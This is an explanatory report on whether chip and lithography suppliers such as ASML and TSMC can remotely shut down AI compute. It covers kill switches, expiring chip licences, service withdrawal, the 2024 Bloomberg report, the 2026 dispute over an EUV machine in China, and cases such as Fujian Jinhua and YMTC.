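# Can Chip and Lithography Vendors Remotely Shut Down a Rival's AI Compute?

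## How AI chips are made and what suppliers control after a sale

An AI chip is a processor for training and running artificial-intelligence models, and a lithography machine is the factory tool that prints a chip's circuits onto silicon. Customers buy both outright, but suppliers continue to service machines, replace worn parts and update software, which gives them some power to slow or stop the equipment. A vendor-held switch is any means by which a supplier can stop or degrade equipment after selling it. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, had ways to disable the most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. Since 2025 governments and companies have argued over similar controls in AI chips.

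Such switches attract interest because AI development depends on computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that governments can restrict access to chips because they are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are easy to share. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, bases its prediction about the race between the United States and China on the same concentration, specifically TSMC's dependence on equipment from America and its allies.

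Some strategists ask how one party could stop a rival's AI project in a crisis. A software stop command or an unrenewed licence looks faster and less violent than sabotage or war. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such licensing as a "pause button" that works even after the hardware is in place. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, considers an off-switch especially valuable if the risks change suddenly, for instance because a leading laboratory finds that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems. Under both proposals, however, regulators or treaty partners would grant permission. Petrie's main adversary is a clandestine private project with a budget of about a billion dollars, and he treats a hostile state that possesses the chips as the harder, "ambitious" case.

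### From design to data centre

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei had together delivered about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and more than 66% of the computing capacity in use.

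Most designers do not manufacture their own chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, explains that design takes a year or longer and that engineers fit each design to one particular process at a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. They rely on technical data from that fab, so they can't simply move a finished design to another company's plant. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, and Epoch AI puts its share of the world's advanced chip fabrication at about 90%. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, but the company is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

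Production starts with photomasks, which carry the circuit patterns and work like stencils. The fab coats a wafer, usually a disc 300 millimetres across, with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects a mask's pattern onto the coating with ultraviolet light. The fab develops the coating, which leaves gaps in it, and etches the pattern into the material underneath through those gaps. It repeats this cycle layer by layer, over hundreds of steps, until the transistors and wiring are complete.

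The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern the machine can print. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the older and more widely sold kind. Its most advanced machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and can print features of 38 nanometres, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and ASML is the only company that makes the machines. According to ASML, one laser pulse flattens a tiny droplet of molten tin and a stronger one vaporizes it into a plasma that emits EUV light. The process repeats 50,000 times a second.

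A fab can use DUV machines to print finer features than a single pass allows by printing one layer in several passes, which is called multi-patterning. The extra passes add process steps, and small alignment errors accumulate between them. EUV avoids these problems, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has relied on DUV for 7-nanometre chips, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the method as inefficient, hard to scale and prone to defects, and as increasingly uncompetitive from the 5-nanometre generation on, where the most advanced AI chips are. A chipmaker without EUV can therefore still make AI chips, but fewer of them, at higher cost and of an older generation.

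Once the processor is made, TSMC packages it with high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The packaged chips then go into servers, and the servers into data centres. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships and that packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before shipping. Installation adds more time after delivery. Since US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, its Ascend chips, roughly 6% of the AI chips of 2025, have come from manufacturers outside this supply chain.

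### Three kinds of vendor-held switch

In the second quarter of 2026, ASML earned €2.8 billion, about 30% of its €9.3 billion revenue, from machines it had already sold (ASML, 2026). This "installed base" category covers maintenance and upgrades, such as making a machine expose wafers faster, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML's annual report for 2025 also describes support engineers who diagnose machines in the field and maintain them before they fail.

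A vendor can end this relationship by refusing to supply engineers, spare parts, updates or support, which is called *service withdrawal*. A more direct method is a *remote shutoff*, in which the vendor sends the machine a stop command over a connection. Equipment can also be designed with an *expiring permission*, so that it stops by itself unless it regularly receives fresh authorization.

Expiring permission for AI chips usually takes the form of offline licensing, in which someone can carry signed licences to a chip that has no network connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licence as a small file that names one chip and the number of clock cycles it may run. The chip halts when it has used them up. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for a milder version, in which the chip keeps running at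 reduced capacity. Chipmakers would have to adopt these designs, whereas service contracts are already ordinary business.

How useful any of these switches is against a given rival depends on what must be connected, who must act, how soon the effect comes, and whether anyone can undo it.

| | Remote shutoff | Expiring permission | Service withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be connected? | The machine, at the moment of the command | Nothing permanently, but new licences must reach the chip | Nothing |
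| Who acts? | The vendor sends a command | The vendor or regulator with the signing keys stops issuing licences | The vendor keeps back engineers, parts and updates |
| How soon does it work? | At once, if the command arrives | When the current licence runs out | At the first fault or worn part that the owner cannot deal with |
| Can anyone undo it? | The vendor can, if the command only locks the software; damaged hardware needs repair | A new licence restores the chip, unless the keys are lost | The vendor can resume service |

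Sastry and colleagues observe that whoever holds a chip also controls its power supply and network cable, and can shut other people out by unplugging it. They are discussing unwanted users, but the same applies to vendors, since a rival that expects a stop command can disconnect the network cable first. Petrie argues that no "off" signal will reliably reach AI chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places, so their permission to run has to expire unless renewed.

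That solution takes time to work, and legitimate owners' chips also stop if the licensing service breaks down. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a lost connection. But a rival's chips would also keep running until their licences expire, which could be days after the authorizer decides to stop them.

Withdrawing service requires no network connection or special circuitry, but how soon it stops a machine depends on how quickly parts wear out. Tin droplets in an EUV light source gradually dirty its collector mirror, which typically lasts well over a year before it needs replacing, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. Other parts and faults may stop a machine much sooner.

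### Installed stock and new supply

Installed stock means the AI chips that a party already has, and new supply means those that manufacturers have yet to make and deliver. A switch in a lithography machine affects only new supply. If every EUV machine in the world stopped, data centres would keep their existing chips, and manufacturers could continue packaging and shipping processors already past the lithography stage for up to about four months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the lags. A switch in the chips themselves can disable installed stock without interrupting production at the fabs.

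In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is the common unit of comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. A party that lost all new supply would keep its chips, but if everyone else's stock kept growing at that rate, its share of the total would fall to roughly a third of its former level within a year.

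Old chips remain useful over that time. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also notes that retirements have little effect on the total because recent deliveries are so much larger than old ones.

A partial stop at the fabs might not reduce the output of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main advanced packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. A manufacturer that lost half of its EUV machines could in principle prioritize AI chips and make fewer chips for phones. However, the memory makers also use EUV and have far less slack. Replacing lost machines would also be slow. According to heise online, it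 takes over a year from the delivery of a lithography system until the first chips from a new production line are in shops.

### Three different targets

Discussions of a "rival's compute" often conflate parties in very different positions. One is a Western company, or an allied country, that depends on TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they need a steady flow of new chips to keep growing. A government that wants to stop a company on its own territory can order the owner to close the data centre, so it has little need for a vendor's remote off switch. The switch matters more for data centres in an allied country, where the government's orders do not bind the owner. Google designs its own chips, mainly for its own data centres, so it would control any switch in them, and an outsider could reach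 Google only through its suppliers.

Chinese firms use older imported chipmaking machines and a mix of domestic, legally imported and smuggled chips. About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Nvidia might have some control over its own chips in China, including smuggled ones, but it has none over Huawei's. Chinese customers also rent compute in data centres abroad, which US rules generally permit, according to Epoch AI. The foreign owners can end that access without a shut-off mechanism in the hardware.

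China's chipmakers use DUV machines, so a control that exists only in EUV machines would not affect them. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied this, and no supporting evidence had become public by late July, when Gilli and colleagues wrote about the case. A smuggled machine would already be running without ASML's engineers, so ASML would have no service to withdraw.

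An invader who captured Taiwan's fabs would hold EUV machines that ASML had maintained up to the day of the attack, and would want their future output. A remote shutoff is most likely to work in this case, provided that the command is sent before the occupiers cut the machines' outside connections. Production might fail even without a shutoff, since the fabs also need memory, chemicals and gases from outside suppliers. The invader's existing data centres would keep running, but Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD would lose most of their new supply along with the invader, because their chips come from the same plants. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. Its model includes a Taiwan crisis but covers semiconductors in general, not only AI chips.

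## The 2024 reports about ASML and TSMC and how a remote shutoff would work

The public evidence that chipmaking machines can be shut off remotely comes largely from one news report. Bloomberg published it on 21 May 2024, the day after Lai Ching-te became president of Taiwan, and it ran on Bloomberg Law as *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024). The South African news site TechCentral carried the full text.

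### What Bloomberg's sources described

Bloomberg cited at least four anonymous sources. Two said US officials had privately asked their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts what would happen if Chinese aggression escalated into an attack on Taiwan. Two others said ASML had met with the Dutch government about this threat and reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. They also said the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to assess the risks. Bloomberg did not disclose whether any of the four worked for a government, ASML or TSMC.

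Bloomberg reported that ASML gave an assurance, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration. It did not date the meeting, quote anything ASML said there, or report that anyone had ever tried the shutoff on a working machine. The Dutch simulations concerned an invasion, and Bloomberg published no results from them, so they do not count as a test of the shutoff either.

Several parties had reasons to want a firm assurance. In the view of Frans-Paul van der Putten, a China analyst at the Clingendael Institute in the Netherlands, the US government wanted as many guarantees as possible, while the Netherlands and Taiwan had an interest in saying that the chip supply chain was geopolitically safe (IO+, *How power politics and morality issues invaded ASML's boardroom*, 2024). ASML needs Dutch export licences, so it had a motive to reassure officials, but also to avoid promising them something its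 engineers could not deliver.

Bloomberg attributed the shutoff to EUV machines and did not mention a similar function in DUV machines. ASML had shipped more than 200 EUV machines by then, all to customers outside China, and TSMC had bought more than any other chipmaker.

The sources gave little detail about the mechanism. They said that EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, and that as part of that work ASML can remotely force a shutoff, which would act as a kill switch. This could mean that ASML can send a stop command at any moment over its servicing connection, or that it has to deliver the stop in a software update, which the machine must first receive and install. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) understood the report in the second sense. It also quoted ASML's website, according to which embedded software "steers and controls" all of the company's lithography systems and runs to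 millions of lines of code. TNW guessed that it was "not unlikely" that one of those lines contained a kill switch, but called it uncertain whether ASML could really turn the machines off.

Bloomberg reported in its opening sentence that both ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines, but all the details that followed were about ASML. TSMC owns and runs its factories, so it presumably needs no special switch. Its staff can stop the machines, damage them or refuse to operate them. Bloomberg also mentioned joint service contracts, under which customers such as TSMC do some of the routine maintenance and have access to their machines' systems. Some TSMC employees therefore know the machines well enough to disable them thoroughly, but an occupier could also try to force those employees to repair them.

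ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US departments of defence and commerce did not respond. ASML declined again when TNW asked. Its silence is hard to interpret, because denying the capability would have weakened a useful deterrent and confirming it could have alarmed customers. *美媒:阿斯麦向荷兰政府保证,有能力远程瘫痪台积电位于台湾地区最先进的极紫外光刻机*, an article by 倪 and 李 in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, cites the technology entrepreneur Luo Guozhao as saying that people in the industry know about such remote functions but do not discuss them openly, because they harm a company's image.

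Many other outlets repeated the story, and some changed it. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* described ASML as having installed a kill switch in a machine it had sold to TSMC, and as having run the invasion simulations itself. Bloomberg had reported neither. Its sources described an ability that comes with servicing, which need not involve any purpose-built component or program. These retellings all go back to the same anonymous sources, so they add no evidence for the claim.

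### What Liu and Wu said on the record

Bloomberg ended its report by quoting Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, to hint that an invader would find the machines out of order. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," Liu had told CNN, adding that a military invasion would make the factory "non-operable". Bloomberg dated the interview to September, and the version in the Taipei Times (2024) has "September last year", which would be 2023. But the remark appears in the transcript of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022) for 31 July 2022, almost two years before Bloomberg's report and days before Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

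Zakaria had asked whether TSMC's importance protected Taiwan or tempted Beijing to seize the company. Liu's full answer also gives a different reason from the one Bloomberg's readers might assume, which is that a plant this sophisticated depends on Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and "engineering software diagnosis". CNN's rush transcript has him calling this a "real time correction with the outside world", but *TSMC chairman*, van Gerven's article for the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips, gives the more plausible "real-time connection". An invader would lose that connection, and the plant would stop working.

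Liu was describing factories that fail because outsiders stop helping, and he did not mention a stop command. But his reference to software diagnosis is evidence from the customer's side that outside suppliers were helping TSMC diagnose software problems in real time in 2022. That would normally require some kind of data link, though he did not describe one or name ASML.

Two days after Bloomberg's report, Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, answered a lawmaker's question about the shutoff. "According to today's smart chip manufacturing technology, it can be done," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). Wu added that this was true of machinery in any industry, provided that it "is linked online".

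Wu was making a general point about networked machines, although some later accounts treat his statement as official confirmation. He did not claim to know of an agreement with ASML or of a particular function in its products. Luo made much the same argument in the *Global Times* article. He said that many machines have network functions so that the maker can upgrade them remotely or collect data to diagnose faults, and that in an extreme case someone could use the same functions for sabotage. Both statements make a remote shutoff plausible, but neither man claimed to know whether ASML had built one.

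### The 2026 dispute over a machine in China

ASML's connections to its machines came up again in June 2026, in the dispute over whether an EUV machine had reached China. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had raised that suspicion with ASML's senior managers in a series of meetings. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) is the fullest account outside Bloomberg. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML prepared a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China", which circulated among officials in Washington. In the document, which Bloomberg saw, ASML listed 314 EUV machines as in use worldwide and 26 as decommissioned, with none in China.

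To support the count, ASML wrote that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across its EUV machines. It also wrote that customers could not move a machine without its help because the handling is so specialized. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, an EUV machine weighs 180 tons and travels on several aircraft, and the only one SMIC ever bought is still in the Netherlands.

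Senior US officials told Bloomberg anonymously that ASML was not acting in good faith and had exported equipment related to EUV machines, including systems for transporting them. They declined to provide documents and did not claim to have proof of a working machine in China. ASML also denied the narrower accusation about related equipment, telling Reuters that it had never shipped "any component, module or equipment specially designed" for an EUV machine to China (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) pointed out that US officials had voiced such suspicions before without producing evidence, and that the accusation left ASML having to prove a negative.

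Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma (2026) stayed close to the government's usual wording in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*. He told parliament on 10 July that the authorities act when enforcement gives them cause, and that it gave them none at present. He refused to discuss in public what the United States had or had not shared, and agreed with the questioner that unproven allegations should not steer Dutch export controls. A week earlier, in the internal note *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), his civil servants had described Bloomberg's article as passing on "geruchten" (rumours). None of the eight parliamentary questions asked whether ASML could shut a machine down, and the minister did not raise the subject.

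ASML's document is the best public evidence that the company keeps a live connection to its EUV machines. ASML was answering a specific question from officials, and a false answer could have seriously harmed the company. But the document is ASML's own account, and the public has seen it only through Bloomberg's description and a few quoted phrases.

The connection would also be of limited use for tracking machines. A decommissioned machine presumably no longer sends data, so ASML would have to account for those 26 from its records and its part in moving them. ASML also could not use the connection to detect a machine it had not built, such as the EUV prototype that Reuters reported in December 2025.

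### Why monitoring does not prove a stop command

A vendor can monitor a machine without being able to control it. The machine only has to send regular messages about its temperature, output and faults, and doesn't have to accept any instructions. If the messages stop, the vendor knows that something has happened. Some factories and power plants enforce this with a device that physically allows data to flow only outward, so the vendor can read the sensors but cannot send anything back.

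ASML's claim that it can detect a "loss of connectivity" is equally consistent with such an arrangement and with full remote control. It also implies that an EUV machine can lose its connection and that ASML finds out afterward. If this happened in an occupied fab, ASML would get the warning just as it lost the means to respond.

The quoted phrases from the document concern detection and transport, and none mentions a stop command. This is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because Lutnick asked about where the machines were, and a company that sells to chipmakers in several countries has little reason to advertise that it can switch off their factories.

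The document gives a somewhat stronger hint about another design, in which EUV machines need a permission that expires unless ASML renews it over its connection. If the machines worked this way, ASML could have told the Americans that a smuggled machine would be useless, which would have answered their concern more convincingly than a count of machines. None of the published accounts of the dispute mentions that argument. The most likely explanation is that the machines do not work this way, although ASML could also have made the point in private.

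Monitoring would still help ASML carry out a remote shutoff if it were able to. The company would have to stop TSMC's machines in Taiwan without stopping machines elsewhere, including those in TSMC's plants abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML claims to know the location of every EUV machine it has built, so it should be able to identify the ones in Taiwan.

ASML thus appears to have a connection to each machine and to have written the software that controls it, which are two of the three things a remote shutoff requires. The third is permission to change the machine's behaviour through that connection, and the only evidence that ASML has it comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

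### From ASML's service centre to the machine

Neither Bloomberg's sources nor ASML's document described the route a shutoff command would take, so the steps below are inferred from how factories commonly give equipment makers remote access. ASML's arrangement with TSMC may differ at any step.

The route ends at the machine's own computers, which run ASML's software. That software moves the wafer and the mask, fires the light source and corrects for tiny disturbances. The computers also accept commands from the fab. Many fabs use GEM, an interface standard published by the industry association SEMI, which defines commands for starting, stopping, pausing and aborting a machine's work. The factory's own host computer sends these commands, and an operator at the machine can take control back from it. This supports Wu's general point that a remote command can stop networked chip machines, but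 in normal operation the chipmaker sends that command.

A gateway, which is a computer or firewall that restricts which data may pass, normally sits between the machine and the outside world. The chipmaker controls it, and TSMC has strong reasons to keep it strict, because its production settings are among its most valuable secrets and it also holds the chip designs of competing customers. ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, according to TechCentral's text of the Bloomberg report. If so, something must separate the data ASML needs for maintenance from the data it may not see. The gateway is a natural place to do this, and it can also block incoming commands.

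ASML controls the service centre on the other side, where its specialists receive the machines' data and advise the engineers on site. An office in Taiwan would be of little use after an invasion, so the shutoff command would have to come from another country, probably over one of the undersea cables that carry most of Taiwan's internet traffic. Neither ASML nor TSMC controls those cables, and an attacker might cut them at the start for reasons unrelated to chips.

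Who controls a remote shutoff depends mostly on how ASML logs in to the machines. In many factories, an outside engineer can connect to a machine only after the owner opens a session for that named person, and the session is time-limited and recorded. If TSMC works this way, ASML cannot shut down a machine remotely unless someone at TSMC lets it in, which makes a shutoff a joint decision. If ASML instead has a standing connection with the right to issue commands, it can act alone, and TSMC, its largest EUV customer, must have either knowingly accepted that power or failed to notice it. The first arrangement seems more likely because chipmakers guard their networks carefully, but the published evidence does not settle which one is in place.

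ASML writes the software updates for its machines, and each machine probably checks a digital signature to confirm that an update is genuine. The fab decides when to install updates, because every hour of downtime is expensive and any software change might affect the chips. A shutoff hidden in a new update would therefore have no effect until the fab installed it, unless ASML had already put the shutoff in the machine's software.

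People on site can carry out several of these steps without any outside connection. According to Gilli and colleagues, ASML has roughly 10,000 customer-support engineers working in its customers' fabs worldwide, in twelve-hour shifts, day and night. An ASML engineer at the machine, or a TSMC technician with the right access, could lock it directly. In the first hours of an invasion, this local shutdown may be more dependable than a command from the Netherlands, as long as the staff are still at work and willing to do it when they might prefer to be with their families.

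### What a stop could consist of

An ordinary stop command is not enough to stop an occupier from using a machine, because it ends only the current job and an operator can start the next one. A useful shutoff also has to prevent a restart. It might do this in several ways, and none of the sources that describe ASML's shutoff specify which, if any, the company has.

The simplest method is a software lock. The machine remains intact but cannot run until ASML supplies a code or a fresh copy of the software. This method suits an uncertain crisis because ASML can reverse the lock if the invasion never comes.

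ASML could also erase or alter the settings that keep the machine accurate. An EUV machine works within tolerances often smaller than an atom, as Gilli and colleagues explain, and small deviations in alignment, temperature or vibration reduce the share of usable chips. A machine without its calibration data might still run but produce mostly scrap. The occupiers would find a slight change harder to notice than a lock, and they could spend weeks looking for the cause.

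A damaging command would go further and make the machine harm its own parts. Whether this is possible depends on the machine's protections. Industrial equipment usually has safety circuits that work independently of the main software to prevent such damage. If the command did work, repairs would need new parts from ASML's suppliers, so TSMC would lose the machine even if Taiwan repelled the invasion.

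Withholding updates, a form of service withdrawal, is the mildest measure. It does not stop the machine immediately, because the machine continues to run the software it already has.

| Form of stop | If the fab is already offline | What the occupiers need to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Software lock | It fails, unless ASML installed a trigger beforehand | ASML's code, or a way around the lock |
| Altered settings | It fails, unless ASML installed a trigger beforehand | A saved copy of the settings, or engineers who can recalibrate the machine |
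| Damaging command | It fails, unless ASML installed a trigger beforehand | Replacement parts and people who can fit them |
| Withheld update | It works as usual, but slowly | Nothing at first, and later their own fixes for software faults |

TSMC's role in maintenance could make the first two less durable. Its technicians already have access to the machine's systems under a joint service contract, and they may keep backups of the settings. Occupiers who captured both the technicians and the backups would have a better chance of getting the machine running again than those who captured only the machine. A lock that required a code held outside Taiwan would hold longer, because nobody in the building could reveal the code.

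### If the fab cuts the link first

An occupier that has followed the news since 2024 would know to disconnect the machines early, by closing the gateway or unplugging a cable. TSMC might cut the link itself at the first sign of trouble to keep Chinese hackers out of its network, which would also shut out ASML.

Once the machines went offline, ASML could no longer send a command, and it could not be sure why it had lost contact. An earthquake, a power cut, a damaged cable and an invasion would look much the same from the Netherlands. ASML would therefore have to act while the machines were still online, and probably before it was certain that an occupation would succeed.

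Acting early on a false alarm would interrupt the supply of advanced chips to TSMC's customers, including Nvidia and Apple. A reversible lock would reduce this harm, but only if the connection lasts long enough for ASML to send the unlocking code, or if an engineer on site can enter it. Whoever had to approve an irreversible command would have good reason to wait, which makes it more likely that the connection would be gone by the time they decided.

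ASML could avoid the race by installing a trigger in advance. The machine would count the days since its last contact with ASML and lock itself after a set number, so cutting the cable would start the countdown instead of preventing the shutdown. The drawback of such an expiring permission is that a long network failure in peacetime could halt TSMC's production. No source has reported such a timer in an EUV machine. Bloomberg's sources described a shutoff that ASML forces remotely, and the 2026 document described ASML detecting a loss of connection.

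Some analysts doubt that the stop command matters much. Van der Putten told IO+ that the machines do not function without ASML's maintenance, and the article concluded that ASML could simply do nothing instead of pressing a button. On that view, a remote shutoff would only stop production sooner, denying an occupier the chips it could make between capturing the fab and the first fault its own people could not repair. Gerrit van der Wees, a former Dutch diplomat, argued in the same article that by the time China invaded or blockaded Taiwan, the chips that mattered would already be in its planes and ships. He was talking about weapons, but the same argument applies to the AI chips already in Chinese data centres.

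If the occupiers cut the link in time and nobody on site had disabled the EUV machines, they would keep running with the software and settings they had that day, for as long as the people in the fab could maintain them.

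## How long chipmaking machines run without the vendor's parts and engineers

Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that EUV machines "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, according to the report's text on TechCentral, but they did not say how quickly. That depends on how often a machine fails in a way that only ASML can repair. ASML does not appear to have published that figure, though it has published some information about wear and downtime. Other evidence comes from three cases in which Chinese chipmakers lost their suppliers' help or seemed about to lose it.

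### What wears out and what drifts

The light source wears faster than any other part of an EUV machine. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019), a set of slides from ASML, explains how it works. Gas pressure pushes molten tin through a filter and a vibrating nozzle, which breaks the jet into droplets 27 micrometres across. A laser hits the droplets as they fly past at 80 metres a second. Hydrogen flowing through the vessel slows the tin ions thrown out when the droplets explode, and turns tin on the collector mirror into a gas that pumps can remove.

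This cleaning is imperfect, so the mirror gradually reflects less light. In a conference talk summarized in Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, ASML's Matthew Graham said that a collector's performance dropped by 10% after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of continuous running. If a mirror kept losing a tenth of its remaining reflectivity every 46 days, its reflectivity would fall to about 81% of the original after 90 days and 43% after a year. The fab could compensate by exposing each wafer for longer, so a worn collector would reduce output well before it stopped the machine.

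ASML has made this maintenance faster. On the model it introduced in 2019, engineers can swap a collector mirror in under eight hours and refill the tin without a long stop, according to Fomenkov. But the fab still needs a replacement mirror, whose many-layered coating has to match the wavelength of the light across its whole surface.

DUV machines get their light from a laser rather than a tin plasma, and the immersion models, which print the finest features, keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. DUV light sources, lenses and wafer stages also have parts that need regular replacement, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* estimates that about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and most of those are DUV machines. The figure shows how durable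 the machines are with servicing, including refurbishment by ASML, but not how long they last without it.

Both kinds of machine also drift out of adjustment. ASML's software corrects much of this drift automatically, using measurements of the printed wafers. Fabs take many of those measurements with inspection tools from other companies, above all the American firm KLA. Fortune (2025) reported that China had no domestic alternative to KLA's tools. A fab that lost support for its inspection tools could therefore keep running its lithography machines without noticing that they had begun to print defective chips.

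### What the published downtime figures reveal

The usual measure of reliability is availability, the share of time a machine is ready to work. Around 2012, when chipmakers had only five EUV light sources of this type, Farrar put their availability at up to 70%. Fomenkov reports that by 2019 it was above 85% at customers' fabs, not counting time for upgrades, and that ASML was aiming for about 95%. Chen's summary gives a range of 75% to 95% for mid-2021. In 2025, improving the availability of installed EUV machines was among ASML's main research expenses (Dassen, in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*).

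EUV machines were out of action between 5% and 25% of the time in 2021, even with ASML's engineers and spare parts at hand. This supports the claim that the machines would not last long without help, but it doesn't show how long they run between failures. At 90% availability, a machine that is down for eight hours at a time runs for three days between stops, while one that is down for three days at a time runs for 27 days. The figures also don't separate stops that a customer's own technicians can handle from those that need ASML.

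### Who does the repairs

The joint service contracts between ASML and customers such as TSMC are not public, so exactly how they divide the work is unknown. ASML told American officials in 2026 that its own engineers handle the EUV components it ships to customers' fabs, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*. Chinese fabs with DUV machines can do daily upkeep, but they rely heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules, trace difficult faults and repair or replace major parts, according to 虎嗅网.

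Replacing the vendor's engineers is as much of an obstacle as replacing its parts. Gilli and colleagues explain that an ASML support engineer trains for close to a year before working on a machine unsupervised, and that much of the diagnosis depends on unwritten experience. In one account they cite, an engineer felt a barely perceptible distortion in a cooling hose. If the hose had burst, the whole machine would have stopped.

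One of the centres where these engineers train is in Taiwan, so an invader might capture ASML employees and a store of spare parts along with the machines.

### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Fujian Jinhua was a new Chinese maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, effective 30 October 2018. The South China Morning Post reported that Jinhua had begun trial production that year and had almost finished a US$5.65 billion fab. Yicai Global's *US Bans Sales to Chinese Chipmaker Jinhua as Trade Tensions Deepen* gave its capacity as 60,000 chips a month, probably meaning wafers, but a plant in trial production would have made far fewer.

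Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that KLA and Lam Research, both American toolmakers, recalled their engineers almost immediately. ASML pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second production line. Equipment deliveries also stopped. Managers reassured workers that the company could always find suppliers outside America.

Accounts differ on how long the existing line ran. SemiMedia's *The US ban has caused JHICC operations to stagnate?* (2018) cited late-November media reports that it had shut down completely. But Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* cited a *Financial Times* report that production would halt by March 2019, when Jinhua ran out of imported materials. By these accounts, the plant stopped between one and five months after the ban, and no other supplier kept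 it running.

Neither account mentions machines breaking down, so Jinhua's case doesn't measure how long machines last. Jinhua also lost its technology partner, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which dissolved the team developing the memory. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua went back to Taiwan. With an unfinished process, few experienced staff and dwindling materials, Jinhua would have struggled even if its machines had been perfectly maintained. An invader in Taiwan could face the same shortages, although it would be taking over mature production lines.

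### YMTC after October 2022

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of flash memory, already had a working factory when it lost its suppliers' support. New US export rules took effect in October 2022, and within days Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun or were preparing to withdraw their staff, according to Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory*. The suppliers suspended support for tools already installed at YMTC and temporarily stopped installing new ones (Mezha.Media's *American suppliers have suspended work with a major Chinese manufacturer* (2022)).

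According to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024), YMTC was still making 3D NAND, flash memory with cells stacked in layers, almost two years after toolmakers cut it off, and its 232-layer designs could compete with those of Samsung and Micron. Many observers had expected the cutoff to end YMTC's advanced production. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* ended with "No More 3D NAND".

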